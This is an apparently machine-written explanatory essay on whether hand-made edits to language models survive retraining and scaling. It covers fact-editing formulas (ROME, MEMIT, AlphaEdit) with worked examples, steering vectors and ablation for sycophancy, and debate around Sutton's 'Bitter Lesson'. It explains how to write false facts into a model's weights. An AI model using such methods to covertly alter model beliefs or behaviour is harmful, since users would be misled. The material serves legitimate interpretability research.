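# Whether hand-designed edits to learned representations survive scaling and retraining

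## Edits to a model's internals and what it means for one to survive

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers that training has adjusted until the network predicts text well. The usual ways to change how such a model behaves are to train it further or to reword the prompt. Researchers can also change it by hand, by working out which internal numbers matter for some fact or behavior and altering them directly. Such edits take little computation and can be fairly precise. But developers keep retraining their models and replacing them with bigger ones, and an edit that lasts only until the next round of training may be of little use. In computer vision, speech recognition and game playing, learned parts replaced hand-designed ones as computing power grew, and some people expect learned methods to replace hand-made edits too.

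### Layers, weights and the residual stream

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, of which GPT-3 has 96. An edit can change either the model's weights or its activations. The weights are numbers learned in training, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. The activations are temporary numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text, so they differ with every input.

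A model keeps a running vector for each token, and every layer reads from these vectors and adds its output back to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention components move information between tokens, while MLP components (small feed-forward networks) process each token's vector separately. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. The model predicts the next token from the stream after the last layer. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Later layers take their input from the stream, so changing it at an intermediate layer changes what the model goes on to write.

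### Where the weights come from

Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them so that the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text well but answers questions poorly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a pretrained Llama model with 405 billion weights the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and the calendar for 2009.

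Later stages of training turn this model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and training adjusts the first model's weights so that it produces higher-scoring answers. A newer stage applies reinforcement learning to tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Any further training of an existing model is fine-tuning. It may update all the weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them.

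According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. Companies and hobbyists who download a model often fine-tune it again for their own purposes. So an edited model has a good chance of undergoing further training.

### Three kinds of edit

A fact edit is a computed change to chosen weights, meant to make the model state a new fact. For example, a GPT model completing a sentence about which city the Space Needle is in will reliably say Seattle. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method that changes a single weight matrix in a middle layer so that the model connects the Space Needle with Paris. They wanted the new answer to hold up when the question was reworded. They also wanted unrelated facts to stay the same, which is called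 locality.

A steering vector is a vector that a program adds to a model's activations as it runs, to push its behaviour in one direction without changing its weights. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built one for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. They then gave Llama 2 a message from a user who thought everyone should eat only dessert at every meal. With the vector added, the reply called this a great idea. With it subtracted, the reply rejected the plan and recommended a balanced diet. The program adds the vector at every step of generation, and the model returns to its original behaviour when the program stops adding it. Because the weights don't change, *VIAS* (2026), a more recent steering method, treats the approach as needing far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

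Directional ablation deletes whatever part of a model's activations lies along a chosen direction, which is a unit vector (one of length 1) that tracks a concept or behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tests this on cases where a model answers a trivia question correctly, then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects with something like "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, ablating one direction at every layer cut the rate of these reversals by 4.8 percentage points, or only about a quarter.

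Researchers can ablate a direction while the model runs, as with steering, or make the ablation permanent by editing the weights. Embedded steering is the name for this permanent edit and for the matching one that strengthens a direction.

### How to find a direction

Steering and ablation both need a direction, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a widely used way to get one, called the difference of means. Researchers collect one set of prompts that brings out the behaviour and another that does not, record the activations at some layer for each set, average each set's activations, and subtract one average from the other.

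Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers per token. Three prompts that invite flattery produce the activations (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 7). Three neutral prompts produce (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives the vector v = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives the unit direction d = (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose a new prompt has the activation h = (10, 5). Its component along d is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Ablation computes h − (d · h)d, so it subtracts 10d = (6, 8) and leaves (4, −3), whose component along d is zero. Steering away from flattery subtracts a fixed amount, such as v, and leaves (7, 1), whose component along d is 5. Steering therefore removes half as much as ablation here. On a prompt whose component was already zero, ablation would do nothing, while steering would push the component down to −5.

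In real models, the activations have thousands of entries and every layer yields a different candidate direction, so researchers usually try many and keep the one that works best. Panickssery and colleagues settled on layer 13 for the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The choice of prompts also matters, because the subtraction captures every difference between the two sets. If the flattering prompts were also longer, the direction would partly track length. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, got striking results from a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate", but one pair gives a noisy estimate. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs, where both prompts in a pair were the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end. Aamir and Bin Adil compared activations only within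 the same trivia question, so that the direction would not simply separate hard questions from easy ones.

A bigger assumption is that the model represents the concept as something like a straight line. For some concepts the evidence is good. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that ablating one direction eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a positive–negative emotion direction hurt this kind of judgement in three models, while removing random directions as a control did not. But Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that it is almost certainly false that all or nearly all concepts are clean linear directions. Steering often works on average but has no effect, or the opposite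 of the intended effect, on some inputs. An edit can therefore be unreliable before the model is retrained, so a test of whether it survives has to compare it with how well it worked when it was new.

The difference of means also requires someone to pick the concept in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, with a penalty for using many of them at once. Each unit of this dictionary is called a latent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any given token. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. For *Golden Gate Claude*, a 24-hour online demonstration, Anthropic increased that latent's activation, and the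 model began to mention the bridge in most of its replies, for example suggesting that a user who asked how to spend $10 drive across it and pay the toll.

A latent gives an editor another direction to add or remove. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the dictionary's entries as candidates that need further evidence, rather than as confirmed estimates of the directions a model really uses. In the largest of the Claude dictionaries, about 65% of the latents never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

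### Four senses of survival

Suppose a developer edits a model's weights and a customer then fine-tunes the model. The edit persists in the weights if comparing them before and after fine-tuning shows that the change is still there. It persists in behaviour if the model, when run, still acts as the developer intended. An edit can persist fully in one sense and not at all in the other.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, amplified a direction for short answers in the weights of five models and then fine-tuned them in the ordinary way. On 300 prompts that asked for a very brief summary, answers from one of the models, SOLAR-10.7B, averaged 126.5 tokens before the edit and 72.1 after it. After supervised fine-tuning on a general set of instructions, the average rose to 128.2, so judging by the answers alone, the edit appeared to be gone.

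The edit had hardly changed in the weights. Glass and colleagues measured how far the edited matrices had drifted back toward their original strength along the steering direction, on a scale where 0 means the edit is intact and 1 means training has fully undone it. Across the five models, the highest value for this edit after supervised fine-tuning was 0.001. Because that measure covers only one direction, they also compared the matrices as a whole, and found that fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any of their 20 runs, which covered two behaviours and two kinds of training. The long answers must have come back by some other route through the network, which the experiments did not trace. The same edited SOLAR model kept its short answers (74.5 tokens) after a separate run of RLHF on different data, so the edit does not fail under all training.

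For most practical purposes, behaviour matters most, and a developer who checked only the weights would have concluded that the SOLAR model was still edited. Behaviour is harder to score, however, because fine-tuning can also degrade knowledge that nobody edited. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) therefore compares edited facts with facts the model learned in pretraining, and finds that the model retains the edited ones less well. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) tests edited facts before and after several kinds of fine-tuning, and finds that some of them decay.

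The other two senses concern a different model. Repeatability means that the same procedure, run afresh on a new model, yields an edit that works there. A procedure can find a direction in a new model and still fail to yield a working edit, as happened in the study of trivia answers. Aamir and Bin Adil ran one procedure on eight models and scored each direction by how well it separated the cases where the model gave in from those where it held firm, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They set a pass mark of 0.70 in advance. No model below 7 billion weights reached it, but three larger ones did, with scores of 0.778, 0.720 and 0.710. In the model that scored 0.710, a Llama with 8 billion weights, ablating the direction had no detectable effect on how often the model gave in.

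Portability is a stronger requirement. An edit found in one model must work in another, either directly or through a map that researchers fit between the two. Direct transfer is difficult because the individual coordinates of a model's residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Two models that had learned the same concept equally well could therefore represent it along quite different directions, and if their streams differ in width, a vector from one cannot be added to the other.

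### What the model may go through

Which of these senses apply depends on what happens to the model. Persistence applies only when the same model is trained further, because only then do the edited weights carry over into the new version. Steering vectors differ from edited weights even in this case, because they are stored outside the weights and fine-tuning cannot alter them. But fine-tuning can change the model they are applied to. A developer can then test whether the old vector still works, or compute a new one from the updated model, which Glass and colleagues see as an advantage of steering at run time.

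A larger model trained from scratch starts from random weights in matrices of a different shape. It inherits no edit that training could remove, so only the questions of repeatability and portability apply. The pessimistic forecast from the history of AI, that hand-made edits won't survive scaling, is therefore a prediction that the editing procedures will stop working on larger models or stop being worth the effort compared with ordinary training. Whether a particular edit survives fine-tuning is mostly a separate question.

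It is not always obvious which models were trained from scratch. The five Qwen models in the trivia study had separate pretraining runs, but the two smallest Llamas derive from the 8-billion-weight Llama. A result that holds across all three Llamas is therefore weaker evidence of repeatability than one that holds across the Qwens.

A change of architecture can remove the part of the model that an edit acts on. Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts needs an MLP matrix that works like a lookup table, with the subject as the key. Steering and ablation use the residual stream, which layers only add to. Elhage and colleagues say that such a purely linear stream is very unusual among neural networks, and that even ResNets, the most similar widely used architecture, apply non-linear functions to theirs. In a network without such a stream, researchers would have to find somewhere else to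 make the edit.

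## What the record of hand-built features predicts

The belief that hand-made edits won't last comes mostly from vision, speech and games, where hand-built parts didn't last. Whether the same will happen to edits to language models depends on why those parts failed and whether the edits share that weakness.

### Vision, speech and board games

Around 2010, most programs for recognising objects in photographs worked in two steps. First, a hand-written formula, which training did not change, turned each image into a list of numbers. Then a fairly simple classifier learned from labelled examples which numbers went with which object. One formula, SIFT (1999), picks out distinctive points in an image and records the directions in which brightness changes around each. Another, HOG (2005), records similar information over a regular grid and became a standard tool for detecting pedestrians.

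A convolutional network learns both steps. It slides small filters across the image in several layers and learns the numbers in those filters during training. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered one in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right label was missing from its five best guesses on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on SIFT and other hand-designed descriptors.

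In speech recognition the change came in two stages. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition. Sutton (2019) recounts in *The Bitter Lesson* that many entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical models that did far more computation. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek's joke that the recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Neural networks later beat the older statistical systems. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft replaced the component that matched sounds to phonetic units with a deep network, and the word error rate on a test of recorded phone calls fell from 27.4% to 18.5%.

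DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, after training partly on records of human games. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and beat that version 100–0 the following year. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess the same way. It won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, an open-source chess program that still judged positions with a hand-written formula.

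Stockfish's history shows how a hand-built part goes out of use. Experts had written its formula for evaluating positions from chess concepts and tuned it over many test games. In August 2020, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers added a small neural network that did the same job. Over 60,000 test games, the network gained about 93 points on the Elo rating scale, or 63% of the available points against the formula. For a while the two worked best together. The Chess Programming Wiki records a further gain of about 20 Elo that month from using the network only when the two sides had fairly equal material, and the formula otherwise. The formula was less accurate but faster, and speed mattered more in lopsided positions.

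The developers then kept the formula unchanged for almost three years, hoping it would help them find improvements to the network or the search. It didn't, and they deleted it in July 2023. According to their explanation, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the formula made up about a quarter of the code and added roughly 2 Elo. In one test of 100,000 games, the version without it lost only 676 more games than it won.

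### Sutton's explanation

Rich Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, sees the same pattern in these cases. Researchers build in what they know, which helps at first, but later the gains level off and this knowledge can even get in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from search or learning, which keep improving with more computation. During one research project, the supply of computation looks fixed, so adding human knowledge seems like the only way to do better. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and methods that can't use more of it fall behind.

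Sutton also argues in the essay that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents and build only the methods that discover such things. This point bears more directly on edits, because someone who represents sycophancy as one direction in the residual stream is proposing a simple description of this kind, although it describes what a network has already learned.

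Large language models are an awkward case for the argument. In Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025), a podcast interview, Sutton said that they exploit massive computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from their training text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they scaled enormously but were then limited by the finite supply of human text. If Sutton is right, edits will become obsolete along with the models they act on, which would be no reason to prefer fine-tuning a language model to editing one.

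Sutton also told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about one 70-year period and need not apply to the next 70 years. It is a generalisation from a handful of cases, so how far it applies to a new case depends on how similar that case is to them.

### From features to edits

The argument against edits has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Learned features overtook hand-built ones in vision, speech and games.
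2. They did so because learning gains from more computing power and a fixed human design does not.
3. An edit to a model's internals is a fixed human design in the relevant sense.
4. So edits will fail as models grow and developers go on training them.

An edit could fail in at least three ways. Further training could erase it, learned methods such as fine-tuning could do the same job better, or it could hold the model back. People who cite Sutton against edits don't always say which failure they mean, and the record supports some of these predictions much more strongly than others.

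The record of hand-built features most strongly supports the prediction that learned methods will do better, since a more general method won every contest above. Those contests differ from the usual model edit. ImageNet entrants all wanted the lowest possible error and had a large training set and a lot of computation. Someone who wants to correct one fact in a finished model may care more about doing it in a minute without disturbing anything else. Benchmarks can directly measure whether edits beat training and prompting at such jobs.

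The prediction that edits will hold models back has some support. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge inhibits progress because it takes time away from work on general methods and because it complicates a system in ways that make computation harder to use. Stockfish is a mild example of both problems. Its developers were maintaining a hand-written evaluation formula that made up a quarter of their code and gave almost no benefit. They suggested that deleting it might encourage someone to develop a faster, rougher network for some positions. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the formula, came out in February 2024 with a second network that quickly scores easily decided positions. But an edit is much easier to discard than a quarter of a program. A developer can stop adding a steering vector at any time, and can subtract a change to the weights if nobody has trained the model since.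 Sutton's point about researchers' time therefore applies to edits better than his point about complexity.

The record of hand-built features offers almost no evidence about whether training erases edits. SIFT's formula computes today what it computed in 1999, but researchers stopped using it. Stockfish's formula stayed unchanged beside a network that kept improving, until people deleted it. In all these cases the hand-built part lay outside what training could change, whereas a fact edit or an embedded direction sits among the weights that training adjusts. What happens to it there depends on gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights that makes up training) and can't be inferred from the history of computer vision. None of the historical cases resembles the SOLAR model whose long answers came back after fine-tuning even though the edit stayed almost intact in its weights.

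Sutton also told Patel that training a deep network on something new often interferes catastrophically with what the network had already learned. This is closer than the lesson to a prediction that edits will be erased, but it is a separate claim, and the interference would threaten ordinary learned knowledge as well as edits.

### Objections to Sutton

A week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human design was still essential but had moved elsewhere. People gave convolutional networks their sliding filters because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks argued that a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn this as well. People also chose the architecture and labelled the training images. Brooks wanted any comparison to count everything a solution requires, including the human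 work of preparing the data and the energy used in training.

A reader's comment under the post suggested that both were right, since learned filters had beaten SIFT and HOG, but built-in knowledge could still help if it ruled out only wrong solutions. Brooks later conceded in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that it was critical to drop explicit models of phonemes in speech, and of edges, shape and shading in vision. But Brooks also pointed out that speech recognisers still cut sound into frames of around 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands before any learning starts, using methods that engineers chose because they preserve what human listeners need.

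Some of these remaining designs have lasted better than others. Vision transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, dropped most of the convolutional structure that Brooks defended and matched or beat convolutional networks when trained on enough images, but they still cut each image into a grid of patches. In chess, human design has made a partial return. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, gives its network extra inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. People chose these inputs, and the network learns during training how much weight to give them. The release gained up to 46 Elo over version 17, though the developers also improved the search and much else.

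Michael Nielsen, writing as an interested outsider, objects to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's claim that general methods are ultimately the most effective, because it could mean five years or a hundred. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined roughly 200 million positions a second and judged them with about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis of chess. Yet it is one of Sutton's main examples of search defeating human knowledge. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if the pawn might soon capture something, and the Deep Blue team thought this feature was critical to winning the second game. Nielsen accepts that AlphaZero later did without hand-made features, but guesses that its approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue if someone had tried it in 1997. He also cites physicists who found some problems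 close to hopeless for standard deep learning until they built in the known symmetries.

In the Sequoia interview, Sutton replies that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle. He says they have conflicted in practice because people attached to existing knowledge come to want it to win and play down learning. He made a similar point to Patel, but said there that the psychological part was speculation. If this is the main reason, the premise about causes needs to say that hand-built features lost partly because of computing power and partly because their designers wouldn't let go of them. A researcher willing to discard an edit can avoid the second problem.

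Nielsen's point about timing matters even more for edits. SIFT had to compete for as long as people wanted to recognise objects, but an edit to a model needs to last only as long as people use that model and the versions trained from it, which may be a year or two. If the procedure for making the edit takes few resources and works again on the next model, it can be useful until more general methods overtake it.

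Rogers raises a different difficulty, arguing that any system meant to model human knowledge will keep depending on human contributions. A chess or Go program can generate endless data by playing itself, so more computation gives it more to learn from, but text has to come from people. Fine-tuning a model to be less sycophantic therefore requires human examples or judgements of what counts as sycophancy. A steering vector for the same purpose is computed from hundreds of example pairs, so the choice is often between two ways of using human examples.

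### Which part of an edit people design

Nina Panickssery, who led the work on steering Llama 2, wrote that training a model and then adjusting its activations by some heuristic seems to ignore Sutton's lesson, and asked why one wouldn't train directly for the behaviour, with better data or a better reward. Panickssery answered that some changes are hard to specify in a prompt or a dataset, and that the cleanest way to make them may be to use concepts the model has already learned through an enormous amount of computation. The interpretability company Goodfire also claims that its methods for bringing a model's internals into training are consistent with Sutton's lesson.

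In the discussion that followed, one reader said the obvious reason not to rely on training is that it doesn't always produce what the trainer wanted. Another asked whether Panickssery's answer covers vectors made from contrasting prompts, or only edits to SAE latents, which more plainly use the model's own concepts. Panickssery granted that the objection might be right but left the question open, because a vector from contrasting prompts has far fewer adjustable numbers than a fine-tuned model and so might land closer to a natural concept than training on the same prompts would.

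Some parts of an edit resemble SIFT more than others. People choose the edit's goal, such as making the model flatter less. But they also choose the goal when they fine-tune, by picking the examples or writing the reward, so human choice of the goal can't explain why edits would fail if fine-tuning doesn't.

A steering vector's direction is mostly learned. A person wrote the SIFT formula by hand, whereas the vector's numbers are computed from the model's activations. A model that represents flattery more accurately would yield a different vector from the same prompts. People supply the contrasting prompts, the choice to take a difference of means, and the assumption that the concept is a straight line. This recipe is fixed, and a learned method can outperform it even if the edit keeps exactly the same form.

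Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran a test that shows this happening. They started from an existing method, inference-time intervention (ITI), for making the model Alpaca-7B more truthful. An attention component consists of parallel units called heads, and this model has 1,024 of them. ITI trains a small classifier on each head's output to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones, picks the 16 heads where the classifier does best, and adds a difference-of-means vector to the output of each. If r is the residual stream after the layer, the edit changes it to

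r + α Σ W_h θ_h,

where θ_h is the vector for head h, W_h is the matrix that writes that head's output into the stream, and α is a strength that the researcher sets. Wang and Veitch kept the same 16 heads but let training find the vectors, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. Their edit has the form

r + (a · o) Σ W_h b_h,

where o is the combined output of the layer's heads and training chooses both a and the vectors b_h. The strength a · o now varies with the input. On questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the trained edit did far better than the recipe at making answers truthful while keeping them informative. It did about as well as the same training applied to every head.

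Mathematically, the trained edit is also a very small LoRA, so it counts as fine-tuning as much as editing. A reader in the Panickssery discussion noted that a LoRA can also act almost like a steering vector. Language models tend to have some direction along which activations are large and almost constant whatever the input, and a LoRA that reads from this direction will add almost the same vector every time, as steering does. Steering and light fine-tuning can therefore make nearly the same change to a model, and differ mainly in how the numbers are found. In Wang and Veitch's experiment the learned numbers worked better, as Sutton would predict, but the experiment covered only one behaviour in one fairly small model.

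Researchers also design many edits around a theory of where the network stores a piece of knowledge. This theory is the part most like SIFT, because it is a researcher's account of how the system works.

### Locating a fact before editing it

Meng and colleagues used a procedure called causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and saved all its activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which in one example cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. In a third run they kept the noise but copied back the saved activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovered, those layers carried information about the fact. On average the recovery was largest in early-to-middle layers, so their editing method, ROME, changes a layer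 there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this works fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly, traced each one, and used ROME to replace it with a false one at several different layers. They scored each edit as

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

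Tracing placed many of the facts well outside the layers that ROME usually edits, some in layers 1–3 and others in layers 16–20. Edits at layer 6, the default, still scored 99% on average. Facts with stronger tracing effects at layer 6 were not easier to edit there, as they should have been if editing works best where the model stores the fact. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

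Those percentages probably make the result look cleaner than it is. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation must be between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including constrained fine-tuning of chosen layers, and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the largest gains, about 3 points, came from training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. They had designed this task to match causal tracing, and it has little practical use. Even on this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

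Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what the others contribute. They admit that this is puzzling, since swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages it. They still see some value in tracing, because it helped to show that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better when it acts on that token. Their experiments covered short English prompts and models with up to 6 billion weights.

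Wang and Veitch later found something similar for truthfulness. With the ITI recipe, editing the 16 heads chosen using classifiers clearly beat editing random sets of 16, which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads. With trained edits, random sets often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 randomly selected single heads. Five of these edits worked as well as editing the full set, even though the classifiers had not scored well on any of those five heads. The classifier-chosen heads kept only a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. So the earlier gap reflected how well the recipe suited particular heads, and was weak evidence of where the model represents truthfulness.

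Researchers have continued to localise facts before editing them, and some report that it helps. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) picks out individual neurons and reports better edit success and locality than other methods that locate a fact before editing it. It finds that earlier methods based on causal tracing often disturb facts that are similar to the edited one but unrelated to it. *ManiEdit* (2026) adds a step called pivot localization to an existing editor, EvoEdit, and scores the edited model's answers by their overlap with the target text. The score rose in all six combinations of model and test, in one case from 16.08 to 28.93.

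These gains are compatible with the 2023 result, because Hase and colleagues tested whether one localisation method could pick the right layer. A finer method may still help, especially in limiting damage to other facts. It is less clear that finer methods work because they find where each fact is stored. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) scores every parameter for its influence on a fact, which can take longer than the edit itself. Scoring parameters on only 200 facts, about a quarter of the dataset, worked as well overall as using all of them and gave better locality. The paper concludes that models store similar facts close together. It may also be that the exact location of each fact doesn't matter much, as long as the edit falls in a region of the network where edits tend to work.

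The most direct tests have given little support to the idea that one should edit a fact where the model stores it. Trying different layers and keeping the best has worked well, which fits Sutton's view that search beats a researcher's theory of how a mind works. But ROME reached an average score of 99% at a layer chosen because facts were thought to be stored there, so an edit can work even when the reasoning behind it is wrong.

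## Facts written into the weights, before and after fine-tuning

Editing a fact in a model requires choosing which weights to change and by how much, whether or not the model stores each fact in one place. ROME and two later methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, calculate the change with a formula, and all three are based on the same view of what an MLP component does. Most of their edits work at first, but many of the new facts disappeared when researchers fine-tuned the edited models. The number lost depends heavily on the model, the editing method and the fine-tuning.

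### How ROME rewrites one fact

An MLP component has two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. The first turns a token's vector into a longer list of numbers, and the second, W, turns that list into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues call W's input a key, k, and its output a value, v, so v = Wk. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the tower and the value carries information about it. Changing a fact means replacing W with a matrix that returns a different value for this key and almost the same values for all others.

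To get the key, ROME runs the model on the subject's name after various short pieces of random text and averages what reaches W. It finds the new value by gradient descent, searching for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the search discourages any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower doesn't become some other sort of thing. The weights stay fixed during this search. So the value is learned, and the hand-designed part is the formula that writes it into the matrix:

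Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

v − Wk is the gap between the new value and the current one. C is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of Wikipedia text, showing which directions ordinary keys use most. The edited matrix changes the outputs for ordinary keys less, in squared error, than any other matrix that returns exactly v for the key k.

Suppose keys and values have two entries each, and W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it returns every key unchanged. The Space Needle's key is (1, 1), so its current value is also (1, 1). The value that produces "Paris" is (1, 3), so the gap is (0, 2). Suppose ordinary keys are large in the first entry and small in the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25. Dividing the gap by 1.25 gives (0, 1.6), and multiplying each entry of that by (0.25, 1) gives the rows of the change, (0, 0) and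 (0.4, 1.6). Adding the change to W gives a new matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6).

For the key (1, 1), the new matrix returns (1, 3), as intended. For (1, 0), an unrelated key of the common kind, it now returns (1, 0.4) instead of (1, 0). If C had treated both entries alike, the result would have been (1, 1), so taking account of ordinary keys more than halves the disturbance. This makes the disturbance to rare keys larger, and (0, 1) now gives (0, 2.6). Every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector, (0.25, 1), so the change has rank one, which gives ROME (rank-one model editing) its name.

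Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, using a question-answering dataset called zsRE. When they edited one fact at a time, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. The unedited model already scored 22.2%, because the facts in zsRE are true and it had learned some of them in training.

### Writing thousands of facts

ROME copes badly with long series of edits. In Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, GPT-J answered only 21.0% of zsRE questions correctly after 10,000 ROME edits in a row, which is worse than the 26.4% it scored before any editing. Their alternative, MEMIT, writes all the facts together and no longer insists that each key return its new value exactly. It picks the matrix that minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs:

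Σ_old ‖Ŵk − v‖² + Σ_new ‖Ŵk − v‖²

The solution adds this change to W:

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the new keys, and the columns of R are the differences between their new and current values. C₀ stands for the old keys. Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned in pretraining, so the method estimates C₀ from sample text and multiplies it by a number that sets how much weight the old facts get.

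In the two-entry example, with C₀ equal to the earlier C, MEMIT's change has rows (0, 0) and (0.22, 0.89). The Space Needle's key now returns (1, 2.11), a little over halfway to its target, and the common key (1, 0) returns (1, 0.22). Because the edit is weaker, it disturbs the common key's output less.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J) to keep the change to any one matrix small. It computes what the residual stream should hold after layer 8, then edits the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change needed. MEMIT then reruns the model to measure how much is still needed, layer 4 supplies a fifth of that, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 such edits, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the zsRE questions correctly.

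MEMIT still trades old facts against new ones, and AlphaEdit tries to avoid the trade. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and look for directions that these keys don't use. Together, such directions form the null space. A projection matrix P removes everything from a proposed change except the part that acts on the null space. Because P turns every preserved key k₀ into zero, the layer's output for that key can't change:

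(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀ + ΔPk₀ = Wk₀

Suppose every preserved key in the example had a zero as its second entry. P would then keep the second entry of a key and set the first to zero. AlphaEdit's full formula also penalises large changes, but without this penalty the new matrix would have rows (1, 0) and (0, 3). It would map the Space Needle's key to (1, 3) and give the same output for (1, 0) as before. The edit depends entirely on the second entry of the key, which affects what happens to the edit later.

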